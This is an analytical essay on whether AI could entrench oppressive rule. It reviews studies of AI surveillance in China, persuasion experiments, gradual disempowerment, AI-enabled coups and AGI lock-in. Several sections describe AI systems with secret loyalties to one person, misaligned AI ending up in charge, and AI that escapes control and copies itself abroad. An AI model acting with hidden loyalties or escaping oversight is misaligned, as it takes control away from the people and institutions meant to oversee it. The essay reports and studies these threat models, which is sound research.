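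How much punishing innocent people hurts a regime also depends on the punishment and on who those people are. Warning a million people by text message takes little money or effort, while imprisoning a million takes guards and buildings and removes a million workers from the economy. By a common estimate, China held about a million people in camps in Xinjiang, most of them Uyghurs. The backlash didn't threaten the government, because Uyghurs are a small minority whom it already had under heavy guard. Zero-covid, by contrast, affected the majority in every large city. The calibration dilemma is therefore most serious when a regime's errors affect people whose cooperation it needs.

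### What face recognition did to protest in China

The best quantitative evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja and colleagues examined whether police purchases of face recognition reduced unrest in China. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from face-recognition companies.

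When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to measure whether the AI works. If police buy it where they expect trouble, places with more AI will also tend to have more protest, even if the AI prevents some of it.

Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside the police's control. They predicted when each prefecture was likely to see unrest from 18 weather variables and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Then they tested whether the same favourable conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

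When conditions favoured unrest, it rose less where police had more AI. With an average stock of AI, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable conditions was associated with a rise of 0.92 standard deviations in unrest. With a stock one standard deviation above average, unrest rose by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Beraja and colleagues estimated that the reduction was half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that the analysis mattered more than the footage.

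The reduction of a quarter applies to how strongly unrest responds to favourable conditions, not to the total number of protests. The estimate is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The weather is random but the purchases aren't, so places that bought more AI may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities and found that AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security made no detectable difference, and neither did a prefecture's history of unrest. These checks make it more likely that police AI caused the reduction, though they can't exclude every other change in policing.

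Another concern is that a government that buys surveillance might also censor more news of unrest, which would make unrest appear to fall. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors had generally not targeted reports of local unrest in those years, and that their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. On balance, this is good evidence that face recognition suppressed some local unrest in China before 2021. The data end before modern language models, which may have increased the effect by making it easier to read large amounts of text, but the study doesn't measure that increase.

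A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, an AI company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and the gain included products for commercial customers. Winning such a contract also tripled a company's chance of starting to export. One likely reason for the companies' progress is access to police data, such as street camera footage for training algorithms. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime, whose spending then improves the AI.

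### Selling surveillance abroad

A second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), tracks exports of these products. It compiles 1,636 surveillance AI deals made between 2008 and 2021, using company announcements, news reports and an earlier survey by the Carnegie Endowment. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

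China and the United States differed more in their customers than in their totals. Compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The researchers found no such tilt in American exports. In their sample of the 100 largest economies, mature democracies still signed more import deals for surveillance AI, averaging 18 each compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, partly because mature democracies tend to be richer.

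Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest at home. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did trade in other advanced technologies. The purchases coincided with a decline in political institutions, which Beraja and colleagues measured largely by the conduct of elections. They treat this as a sign that China may be exporting its surveillance state. But a government frightened by protests may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time, and it might have harassed the opposition even without the cameras.

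Carrozza and colleagues think the exports matter most in semi-democratic countries. China built its surveillance over decades on top of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. A government without that history can now buy key components ready-made, which they see as a shortcut for rulers who are dismantling a democracy. The worry is plausible, but their description of China also suggests a limit. If much of China's control depends on people who know their neighbours, the same cameras and software may achieve less in a country without such a local network.

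### Recent protest counts

Since 2020 the evidence on whether AI reduces dissent has consisted mostly of counts of dissent events. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) recorded 5,343 events in China that year, 44% more than the 3,704 in 2024. Carrozza and colleagues cite the rising numbers as a reason to doubt that digital control works as well as people fear. The trend then reversed, and Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events between April and June 2026, 45% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

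Neither change measures surveillance's effect on protest. Protests may have increased in 2025 because more workers went unpaid, for instance, and the increase might have been larger without surveillance. Freedom House thinks that substantially tighter censorship probably explains much of the fall in 2026. If so, many protests left no trace online. The better a government's censorship becomes, the less outsiders can learn about AI's effect on dissent by counting protests.

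The counts also include many protests that don't challenge the government's right to rule. Workers led more than half of the events in the last quarter of 2025, and homeowners were the largest group in the spring of 2026. Carrozza and colleagues note that grievances over wages, land and pollution persist even when censors remove every mention of them. A government can tolerate many demonstrations over unpaid wages as long as they stay local.

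### Suppressing protest and keeping power

These studies are fairly good evidence that AI helps a capable police state prevent some protests and find the participants afterwards. They're much less informative about whether AI can keep a government in power for good. Beraja and colleagues say their results don't show that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. The political scientist Molly Roberts, interviewed by Truex in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, expects AI to resemble social media, which people sometimes used to organise and governments sometimes used to repress.

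The effect of AI surveillance on local unrest is easier to measure than its effect on a government's survival. Beraja and colleagues could estimate the effect on local unrest because China had thousands of incidents in seven years. Crises that could bring down a national government are far rarer, and they may not respond to surveillance in the same way. If AI prevents a quarter of small protests but leaves the underlying grievances alone, the government could be safer, or it could later face a larger revolt that it doesn't see coming. Counts of street protests also don't measure the threat from generals and ministers, who could remove a ruler too.

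## How persuasion and automation could weaken elected government

The best evidence on AI surveillance comes from China, where people already can't vote their rulers out. In a democracy, an oppressive order would first have to arise. This could happen through an AI-enabled coup, or gradually, with elections continuing while citizens lose the means to affect what their government does.

AI could weaken elected government by changing what people believe and want, so that they vote as someone else wishes. It could also do their work, so that the government no longer needs their labour or taxes and has less reason to care how they vote. Persuasion probably requires less capable AI than automation does, so it could matter sooner.

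### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that AI could become much better at persuasion well before AGI. He described feeds that choose what people read, chatbots that argue with them, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise a person on what to say next. None of these tools has to be good at anything else. They could also improve quickly, because conversations with millions of people soon produce data on which remarks change minds, something earlier propagandists learned slowly, if at all.

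Kokotajlo expected political and religious movements to use the tools on their own members as well as outsiders. A movement with more money and data would have better tools and so gain more members, who would supply more money and data. He thought the likely result was fewer, more powerful ideologies, each more uniform and harder to leave. After a reader pointed out that ideologies could become harder to leave without becoming fewer, he accepted that he might have emphasised the wrong change. Either way, people would get worse at reasoning together, and so at noticing and solving society's problems. That could bring forward the point of no return for AI takeover.

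Kokotajlo presented all this as speculation and didn't expect the worst of it. He thought the tools would improve slowly, defences would improve too, and public reasoning would get somewhat worse but not collapse. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment.

He had subtitled the post "AI takeover without AGI or agency?". When a reader objected that it wasn't really about AI takeover, he called the phrase a mistake but still thought an ideology entrenching itself with AI could count as a borderline case. If human leaders run the movement and choose what the tools promote, the result is closer to an oppressive order than to an AI takeover.

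### AI against debaters and canvassers

Researchers can now measure some of what Kokotajlo had to guess. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with people unusually good at changing minds in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

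In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

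The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some had prepared extensively. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

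| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI raised agreement by about 13 points, more than any group of people did. Those groups included debaters who had been coached for two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

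AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were very bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

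The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, recruited from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### From changed opinions to political control

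These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI persuasion. But their objection about low stakes still applies, since the donors gave at most a pound to a cause that many people already admire.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policy positions again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but the drop is probably too large to be an accident of the analysis. A regime that relied on such conversations would have to keep having them, and nobody knows whether repetition would make the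 effects last.

An election campaign needs an effect to last only until polling day. As an invented example, suppose a campaign gets one voter in ten to have such a conversation in the final week, and 5% of those voters switch from the rival candidate. Then 0.5% of all voters switch, which changes the margin by one percentage point. Few voters would chat with a campaign's software for 14 minutes without payment, so one in ten may be too high. A one-point change can decide a close election, but it can't save a government that is losing by ten points, and the other side can use the same software.

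Each participant in the experiments heard one side of an issue, whereas voters usually hear several, so the experiments don't measure how much of AI's effect would survive an opponent's reply. Replies might reduce the effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. Telling people that a message comes from AI seems to offer little protection, since such labels haven't been found to make messages less persuasive.

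The results also give only limited support to Kokotajlo's fear that AI will harden ideologies. The AI persuaded many people to abandon their starting position, which suggests that a chatbot can weaken convictions as well as strengthen them. However, the researchers chose which position the AI argued for, while in ordinary life people can pick a chatbot that agrees with them and talk to it every day.

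AI persuasion would be much more dangerous if one side controlled it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone can use the best models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models will argue for. A government that could make those companies refuse to help the opposition would have an advantage that the opposition could not easily counter. Governments that control television stations have a similar advantage, yet people have lived under them for decades without coming to believe everything they heard. If no side had such control, cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

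### When a government no longer needs its citizens

People could also lose their influence without being persuaded of anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through ordinary competition, without a sudden jump in AI capability or a plot to take power.

People influence companies and governments openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But companies and governments also serve people because they can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it's easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The dependence would end if AI took over people's work.

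The argument starts with the economy. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say the workers' share has been stable for over a century. Companies need workers' labor, so they pay for it, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that switch to AI. Young people also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI will soon have, which makes them easier to replace.

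People might still live well on benefits or dividends, but they would have less and less say in what the economy produces as AI systems and their owners made more of the decisions. In the worst case, people would compete with AI companies for land and energy and could no longer afford necessities.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write most of what people read and serve as their friends, advisers and romantic partners, a harmful belief could spread without depending on the people it harms, and faster than people learn to resist it. Societies took years to adapt to spam and addictive social media, and they might have much less time to adapt to persuasive AI companions.

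The political step matters most for oppression. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need was a major reason states became more responsive to their people. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used AI instead of human staff could ignore its citizens much more easily.

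These changes could reinforce one another. If voters demand a law that protects human jobs, the companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying against it and persuading the public that it is a mistake. If they succeed, they automate more work and have more to spend, while the workers they replace have less. A government that depends on taxing those profits also has a reason to side with the companies. People would then find it hard to protect their jobs by voting, and those who lost their jobs would have less leverage to defend the power of their vote.

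This argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it yet. Workers' share of income has survived every earlier wave of automation, so the argument depends on AI being different. Kulveit and colleagues think it is, because earlier machines did specific tasks and people could move to others, whereas AI might do those too.

The argument from competition is also stronger for companies than for governments. A company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt, but a government can tax or restrict automation by every company within its borders. This would put its economy at a disadvantage if other countries automated faster, and fear of a rival's economy or army could push it to drop these policies. But rich countries already accept some disadvantages of this kind by banning child labour and limiting working hours even when their competitors don't.

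### Would people keep the vote anyway?

Interviewing Rose Hadshar of Forethought for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi objected that retired and unemployed people can vote and that governments still broadly represent their interests. Qureshi suggested that democracies may have come to value everyone having a say, whether or not they work. Hadshar agreed that such ideals matter but doubted that they are enough, because most of the world's people don't live in democracies and ideals could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read.

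Pensioners support the objection more strongly than this reply suggests, since many governments treat them well long after they stop working. But pensioners live in countries where other people still work, and no country has yet tried to stay democratic when it hardly needs anyone's work. Where workers are still needed, a government that ignored an election would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who refuse orders, and this risk protects pensioners' votes along with everyone else's.

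The closest precedents are countries that depend on oil revenue. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway. Only Norway is a democracy. One explanation is that it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other established democracies. Another is that Norway's government still gets most of its revenue from elsewhere, so it needs its taxpayers. If that is the main reason, American democracy would be in danger if the government got nearly all its revenue from AI companies, however strong its institutions were.

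These cases can't show which explanation is right. The Gulf monarchies weren't democracies before they found oil, so they suggest that such revenue helps rulers keep power, but they are weaker evidence that it would bring down an established democracy.

Qureshi also objected that almost nobody, including most of the people who are powerful now, wants power to become so concentrated. Hadshar replied that events might move too fast for these opponents to respond, or that they might not understand what was happening until it was too late. The companies could also buy off potential opponents, because automation could make anyone who owns capital much richer. Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that each loss of influence makes the next harder to prevent.

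These replies are most convincing when the loss is hard to see, such as when a minister comes to rely on biased AI advice. They are less convincing about job losses, because people notice those, and if most workers lost their jobs within a few years, they would still have the votes to elect a different government. Hadshar answers that they might use those votes to demand better benefits but not new limits on the power of the people who pay them.

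### A United States run by a few people

In Hadshar's scenario, Americans still vote. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly using AI that large technology companies have biased in their own favour, so the candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in and influence what everyone believes.

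People who are rich and uninterested in politics aren't necessarily oppressed. If they could elect someone who would break up the companies, but prefer the payments, they have a bad government that they can lawfully remove. The order becomes oppressive once they can't remove the people who really make the decisions. That could happen because no such candidate can get nominated or reach the voters, or because officials and AI systems wouldn't carry out her orders if she won. Hadshar's scenario appears to be oppressive in this sense, since the companies' software helps decide who can stand. In practice, it would be hard to tell whether people could still remove the oligarchs if nobody tried.

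How soon this scenario could happen depends on how much automation each part requires. Today's language models could already help party officials screen candidates and help companies filter the news. But this would give a few companies control only if most people relied on their systems. Qureshi doubted that they would, because people already expect a chatbot to be biased about its own developer. Hadshar thought people might have little choice once news and other content arrive too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She was particularly concerned about how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information, because they can check the powerful in ways that most voters can't.

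Rulers can also make elections meaningless without AI. Hadshar herself mentions Russia, which holds elections but isn't democratic. AI might make this easier in the United States, but the ruler would still depend on Americans to work, pay taxes and obey orders, and they could refuse.

Making strikes harmless requires much more automation, probably AGI and a great many capable robots. Office work may be automated first. Hadshar accepts that human labour could then become more valuable before it loses its value, because companies would still need manual workers. In a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages also rise before they collapse. Workers could use such a period to demand stronger institutions, although rising wages might make the danger harder to see.

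A government that no longer fears strikes may still fear its own soldiers and police. Hadshar thinks that once the military is fully automated, human resistance would make no difference, and a government might lose nothing by cancelling an election. Military purchasing is often slow, though, which could delay that automation.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, also by Hadshar, gives a similar scenario with invented dates. In 2029 an American company builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and AI then improves itself very rapidly. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the executives of two companies are powerful enough to seize the council that controls American AI, but they don't need to, because their systems already steer the council's decisions.

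In this scenario, superintelligence probably comes before the oppressive order is complete, since AI has been improving itself for six years by the time the executives are in control. The economic route therefore only weakly supports the claim that oppression comes first. It would support the claim much more strongly if AI stayed near human level for decades, because companies would then have time to replace most workers before anyone built a superintelligence. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she remains quite worried about scenarios with slower progress, partly because many of the economic changes would take a long time. But if AI never got better than it was when she spoke, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

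The same process might also end with no human in charge. Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies and governments will hand so many decisions to AI that people can no longer direct it, even if nobody intends this. Hadshar says she separates this outcome from rule by a few humans mainly to make the subject easier to analyse, and that much the same forces could lead to either. The distinction still affects which outcome comes first, because the result would be an oppressive order if a few executives could still control the AI systems, but an AI takeover if nobody could.

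## What would make an oppressive order last

An oppressive order that collapses after a few years does much less damage than one that nobody can end, and may be gone before anyone builds a superintelligence. How long an AI-enabled order could last depends on whether AI could prevent what has ended other autocracies.

### How autocracies have ended

People can remain oppressed after an autocratic regime falls. When an autocratic leader loses power, elected leaders may replace his group, a colleague may take over and keep the regime going, or a rival group may set up a new autocracy. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled a standard dataset of 280 autocratic regimes. They report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

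Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018) that regimes led by soldiers don't last as long as civilian ones. Military rulers mostly lose power to other officers, and when they face an economic crisis or mass protests, they often negotiate their withdrawal from government. Concentrating power in one leader makes military regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner. The death of a leader who holds that much power is especially likely to cause a crisis. If AI lets the ruling group shrink to a single dictator, as Ngo expects, the order could depend more on one person's survival.

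Economic failure is another common cause. Geddes (1999) reviewed the research in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* and found strong evidence that regime changes of every kind are more likely during economic downturns. Military defeat by other countries ended Hitler's regime after 12 years. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, and the governments of China and North Korea have already lasted slightly longer.

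The risks from these causes add up. Suppose a failed succession, a coup, a revolt and a foreign defeat each have a 1% chance of ending a regime in any given year. The regime's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then, is about 4%, which gives it an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AI completely removed three of the four causes, the regime would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need a hazard rate below 0.07%. A permanent order therefore has to remove nearly all the risk from every cause, because even one remaining cause with a 1% annual risk would probably end it within a century or so.

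### Caplan on succession and free neighbours

Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) is about the most extreme autocracies, such as Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China. Caplan writes that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep them in power. He writes that the main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

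Caplan thinks succession is the key to making totalitarian rule last. In advance extracts from a book, published on Econlib (2005), he says a totalitarian state with free rivals must learn from them or fall dangerously behind. But learning from them exposes its future leaders to visibly richer and happier societies, and they may lose faith in their own system. His main example is the Soviet Union, where Stalin's successors were less willing to use terror and Gorbachev eventually let the system collapse.

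Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technology would be one that solves the succession problem, and that the most dangerous political change would be a move towards world government. Under a world government, future leaders would have no freer country to compare with their own. Ordinary people could no longer "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* puts it. On Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could help cause a worse one, though he put the chance of a thousand-year world tyranny at 5%.

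Caplan's argument explains the loss of totalitarian zeal better than it explains the end of oppression. Mao's successors abandoned much of his system after he died in 1976, yet the Communist Party still governs China. North Korea has gone through two successions beside a far richer South Korea, and its leaders are still willing to rule by repression.

Living longer might not help dictators much either. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. One would expect this if coups and revolts remove most dictators before old age does. However, the figure is about individual leaders, while Caplan is concerned with what happens to a regime's beliefs when the founders are gone.

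AI could also weaken Caplan's dilemma without a world government. The Soviet Union needed scientists and officials who knew what the West was doing. If AI did a country's research, its rulers could keep up with their rivals while letting fewer people travel or read foreign books. That would require AI about as good at research as people, which would probably come late in the interval or after it.

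### What AI would have to replace

AI short of AGI can help a ruler counter several causes of an oppressive order's failure, but in most cases the ruler would still need people who could refuse to cooperate.

| Cause of failure | What could remove it | How much AI short of AGI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI that continues to enforce the ruler's wishes | Little; it could advise a successor but couldn't hold him to the old policies |
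| Defection by soldiers and officials | Armed robots and AI staff that obey only the ruler | It could help find plotters, but loyal people would still have to arrest them |
| Economic failure | AI and robots that do nearly all the work | It could raise output, but the economy would still need workers and could still slump |
| Revolt | Surveillance that stops people organising, and forces that never refuse to shoot | It already helps prevent some protests; police and soldiers can still change sides |
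| Defeat or a freer example abroad | A decisive military lead, or a world government | It could improve weapons, but rival countries would probably have similar AI |

Existing AI may be most useful to a ruler against his own elite. Surveillance of a whole population wrongly flags many people because organisers are rare, but plotters may be much more common among senior officers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 officers are plotting, and a system finds 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9 plotters and about 10 loyal officers. Nearly half of the suspects would be guilty, and the ruler could investigate all 19 thoroughly.

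Plotters in the elite know the ruler may be watching them, and they can talk in person. The ruler also has to trust whoever runs the surveillance. A security chief who reads every general's messages is well placed to organise a coup himself, and replacing him with software only helps if the ruler can trust the people who maintain it. Surveillance of the elite might therefore lower the risk of a coup considerably without removing it.

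### Loyal AI in place of cooperation

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people. AI that obeys only the ruler could replace the soldiers, officials and workers who can now refuse his orders.

An army of machines that always obeyed one person would make a regime more stable, because it wouldn't switch sides in a crisis as human soldiers can. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers in a coup try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight their own colleagues. An unpopular regime can therefore survive for years because each officer expects the others to defend it, and then collapse in a day when those expectations change.

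Davidson and his co-authors identify three developments that would make coups more likely, even in established democracies:

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could openly put a leader's orders above the law.
- AI systems could have a secret loyalty to someone, which the institutions that use them fail to detect.
- A few executives or officials could have sole access to AI that is far more capable than anyone else's.

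After seizing power, the new rulers could replace even their own supporters with AI. Forethought thinks they might stay in power indefinitely, and that if their coup were in the country with the most advanced AI, they could eventually control the rest of the world.

Holding power probably requires much more automation than seizing it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. But Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society stopped cooperating. A small automated force might have protected those rulers from other soldiers, but it couldn't have run the ports, hospitals and tax offices. Lasting rule against that much opposition would have required AI that could replace most of the country's workers.

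AI systems also won't necessarily be loyal to the ruler. Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the armed forces. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. AI soldiers that reliably refused unlawful orders could make a coup harder than it is with human soldiers, some of whom will follow a popular general.

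Whether AI is required to follow the law, and whom that protects, depends on who sets the rules. In the United States, Congress, courts and AI companies could still insist on this safeguard, though a president could try to override it during a crisis. In China, the Communist Party already controls the army and writes the laws, so AI that faithfully followed those laws would protect the party and do little for people who want to remove it from power.

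### How far the models of 2026 have closed the gap

Forethought stressed in April 2025 that all three risk factors depended on AI "much more advanced" than existed then. Davidson and his co-authors meant AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It would also control robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Openly or secretly loyal AI would be dangerous only once governments and armies relied on it.

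The gap has narrowed most clearly in hacking. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Work that once needed a team of specialists may now need far fewer people, and a small group could disrupt a government's communications or other infrastructure at a critical moment. On this view, some kinds of coup have become a near-term danger.

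Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. This makes sudden disruption harder, but it also meant that a private company chose who could use the model. That is an early and limited form of the exclusive access that worried Forethought.

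Mythos is reasonable evidence that AI could help a small group seize power, but much weaker evidence that AI could help one keep it. Forethought's scenario of someone hacking an automated army is not possible today because no country has one. A group that paralysed a government with cyberattacks would still need people to police the streets and run the ministries. Hacking tools also threaten existing rulers, whose surveillance databases are attractive targets. If rival developers soon build similar models, as they usually do, any advantage will be short-lived.

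AI has also beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations, although the effects faded. The largest remaining gap is in physical work. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. Price is therefore a smaller obstacle than making robots that can do everything a soldier or an electrician does.

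That gap could close quickly. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, progress may speed up so much that the capabilities a coup needs arrive at around the same time. But, as with the tools Amodei describes, such progress would also bring superintelligence closer, leaving little or no time between a coup and superintelligence.

### How AGI could preserve an order indefinitely

Loyal soldiers and workers would protect a ruler from rebellion, but the order could still change when he died or changed his mind. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could prevent this too. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argue that institutions made up of such AI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years.

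To last, an oppressive order would first have to preserve its founders' values accurately. Written rules do this badly because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a modern technology. But an institution could store an AI that had learned its founders' views in detail, then run a fresh copy to answer each new question.

An oppressive order could protect its stored AI by keeping several copies and correcting any that differed from the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at the same point, the chance that most are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. Keeping copies in different parts of the world would also protect against local disasters.

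The AI systems that act on these values would have to stay loyal while learning about a changing world. The institution could regularly reset them to a version it had already tested. It could also have other AI systems supervise them and have several copies judge important decisions independently. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could keep them from hearing it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

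The institution would also have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues consider a case in which it has uncontested military and economic dominance and assigns one AI to watch each person constantly. They estimate that renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person all year would cost $87,600, far more than the average person produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and another decade at those rates would bring the cost down to between about $300 and $15,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need such close surveillance, since it could concentrate on stopping people from building powerful weapons or a rival institution.

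They are more confident that an institution could preserve its values and defend itself than that the AI could be kept loyal. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but say they can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They claim only that such an institution is possible, and leave open how likely anyone is to build one.

Their argument depends on someone solving the alignment problem. They think human-level AI would be enough to maintain the order, which makes the problem easier. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. If nobody solves the problem in time, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge. A ruler who relied on such AI could lose power to it, and the ruler's subjects would be no freer.

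The assumption of dominance is just as important, because a dictator whose country had AGI might be safe from his own people and still lose a war against another country with AGI. Finnveden and colleagues consider a case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a common institution and give it the means to defend itself. Rival powers seem unlikely to agree to a permanent tyranny, but they might create a strong institution for a better purpose, such as banning dangerous weapons, and later lose control of it. This is close to Caplan's worry about world government.

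AGI also doesn't entirely remove the problem of succession. If a dictator's AI will obey his heir after he dies, the heir can change the policy and may have a reason to hasten the dictator's death. If the AI will obey only the dictator's stored wishes, his family and allies will never hold power, which gives them a reason to stop him from building it. He might avoid this by living for a very long time or by replacing his allies first. But the plan is risky while he needs other people's help, and he might not want to bind himself to his present opinions.

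### Could AI make autocracies less secure?

Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he argues that autonomous AI is escaping the control of law and government everywhere. He calls this "a-legality" because software's actions are neither legal nor illegal, since ideas such as intention and punishment make no sense when applied to it. He gives four reasons why even the strictest autocracy would have trouble with it.

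One threat to an oppressive order is that AI can cross borders. A strong secret police may stop dissidents at an airport, but foreign hackers and AI agents can attack from anywhere. Mythos makes this danger more serious. But democracies face it too, and an autocracy can more easily cut its people off from the global internet. The danger would also shrink under a world government, which would have no foreign enemies.

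Veitch also points out that autocracies rule by threatening people, and that nobody can threaten or imprison an AI agent. But a government has less need to punish software it controls, because it can delete, retrain or disconnect it. The government can also punish people who use AI against it. The argument is much stronger for AI that has escaped everyone's control and copied itself onto computers abroad, where the government can't reach it.

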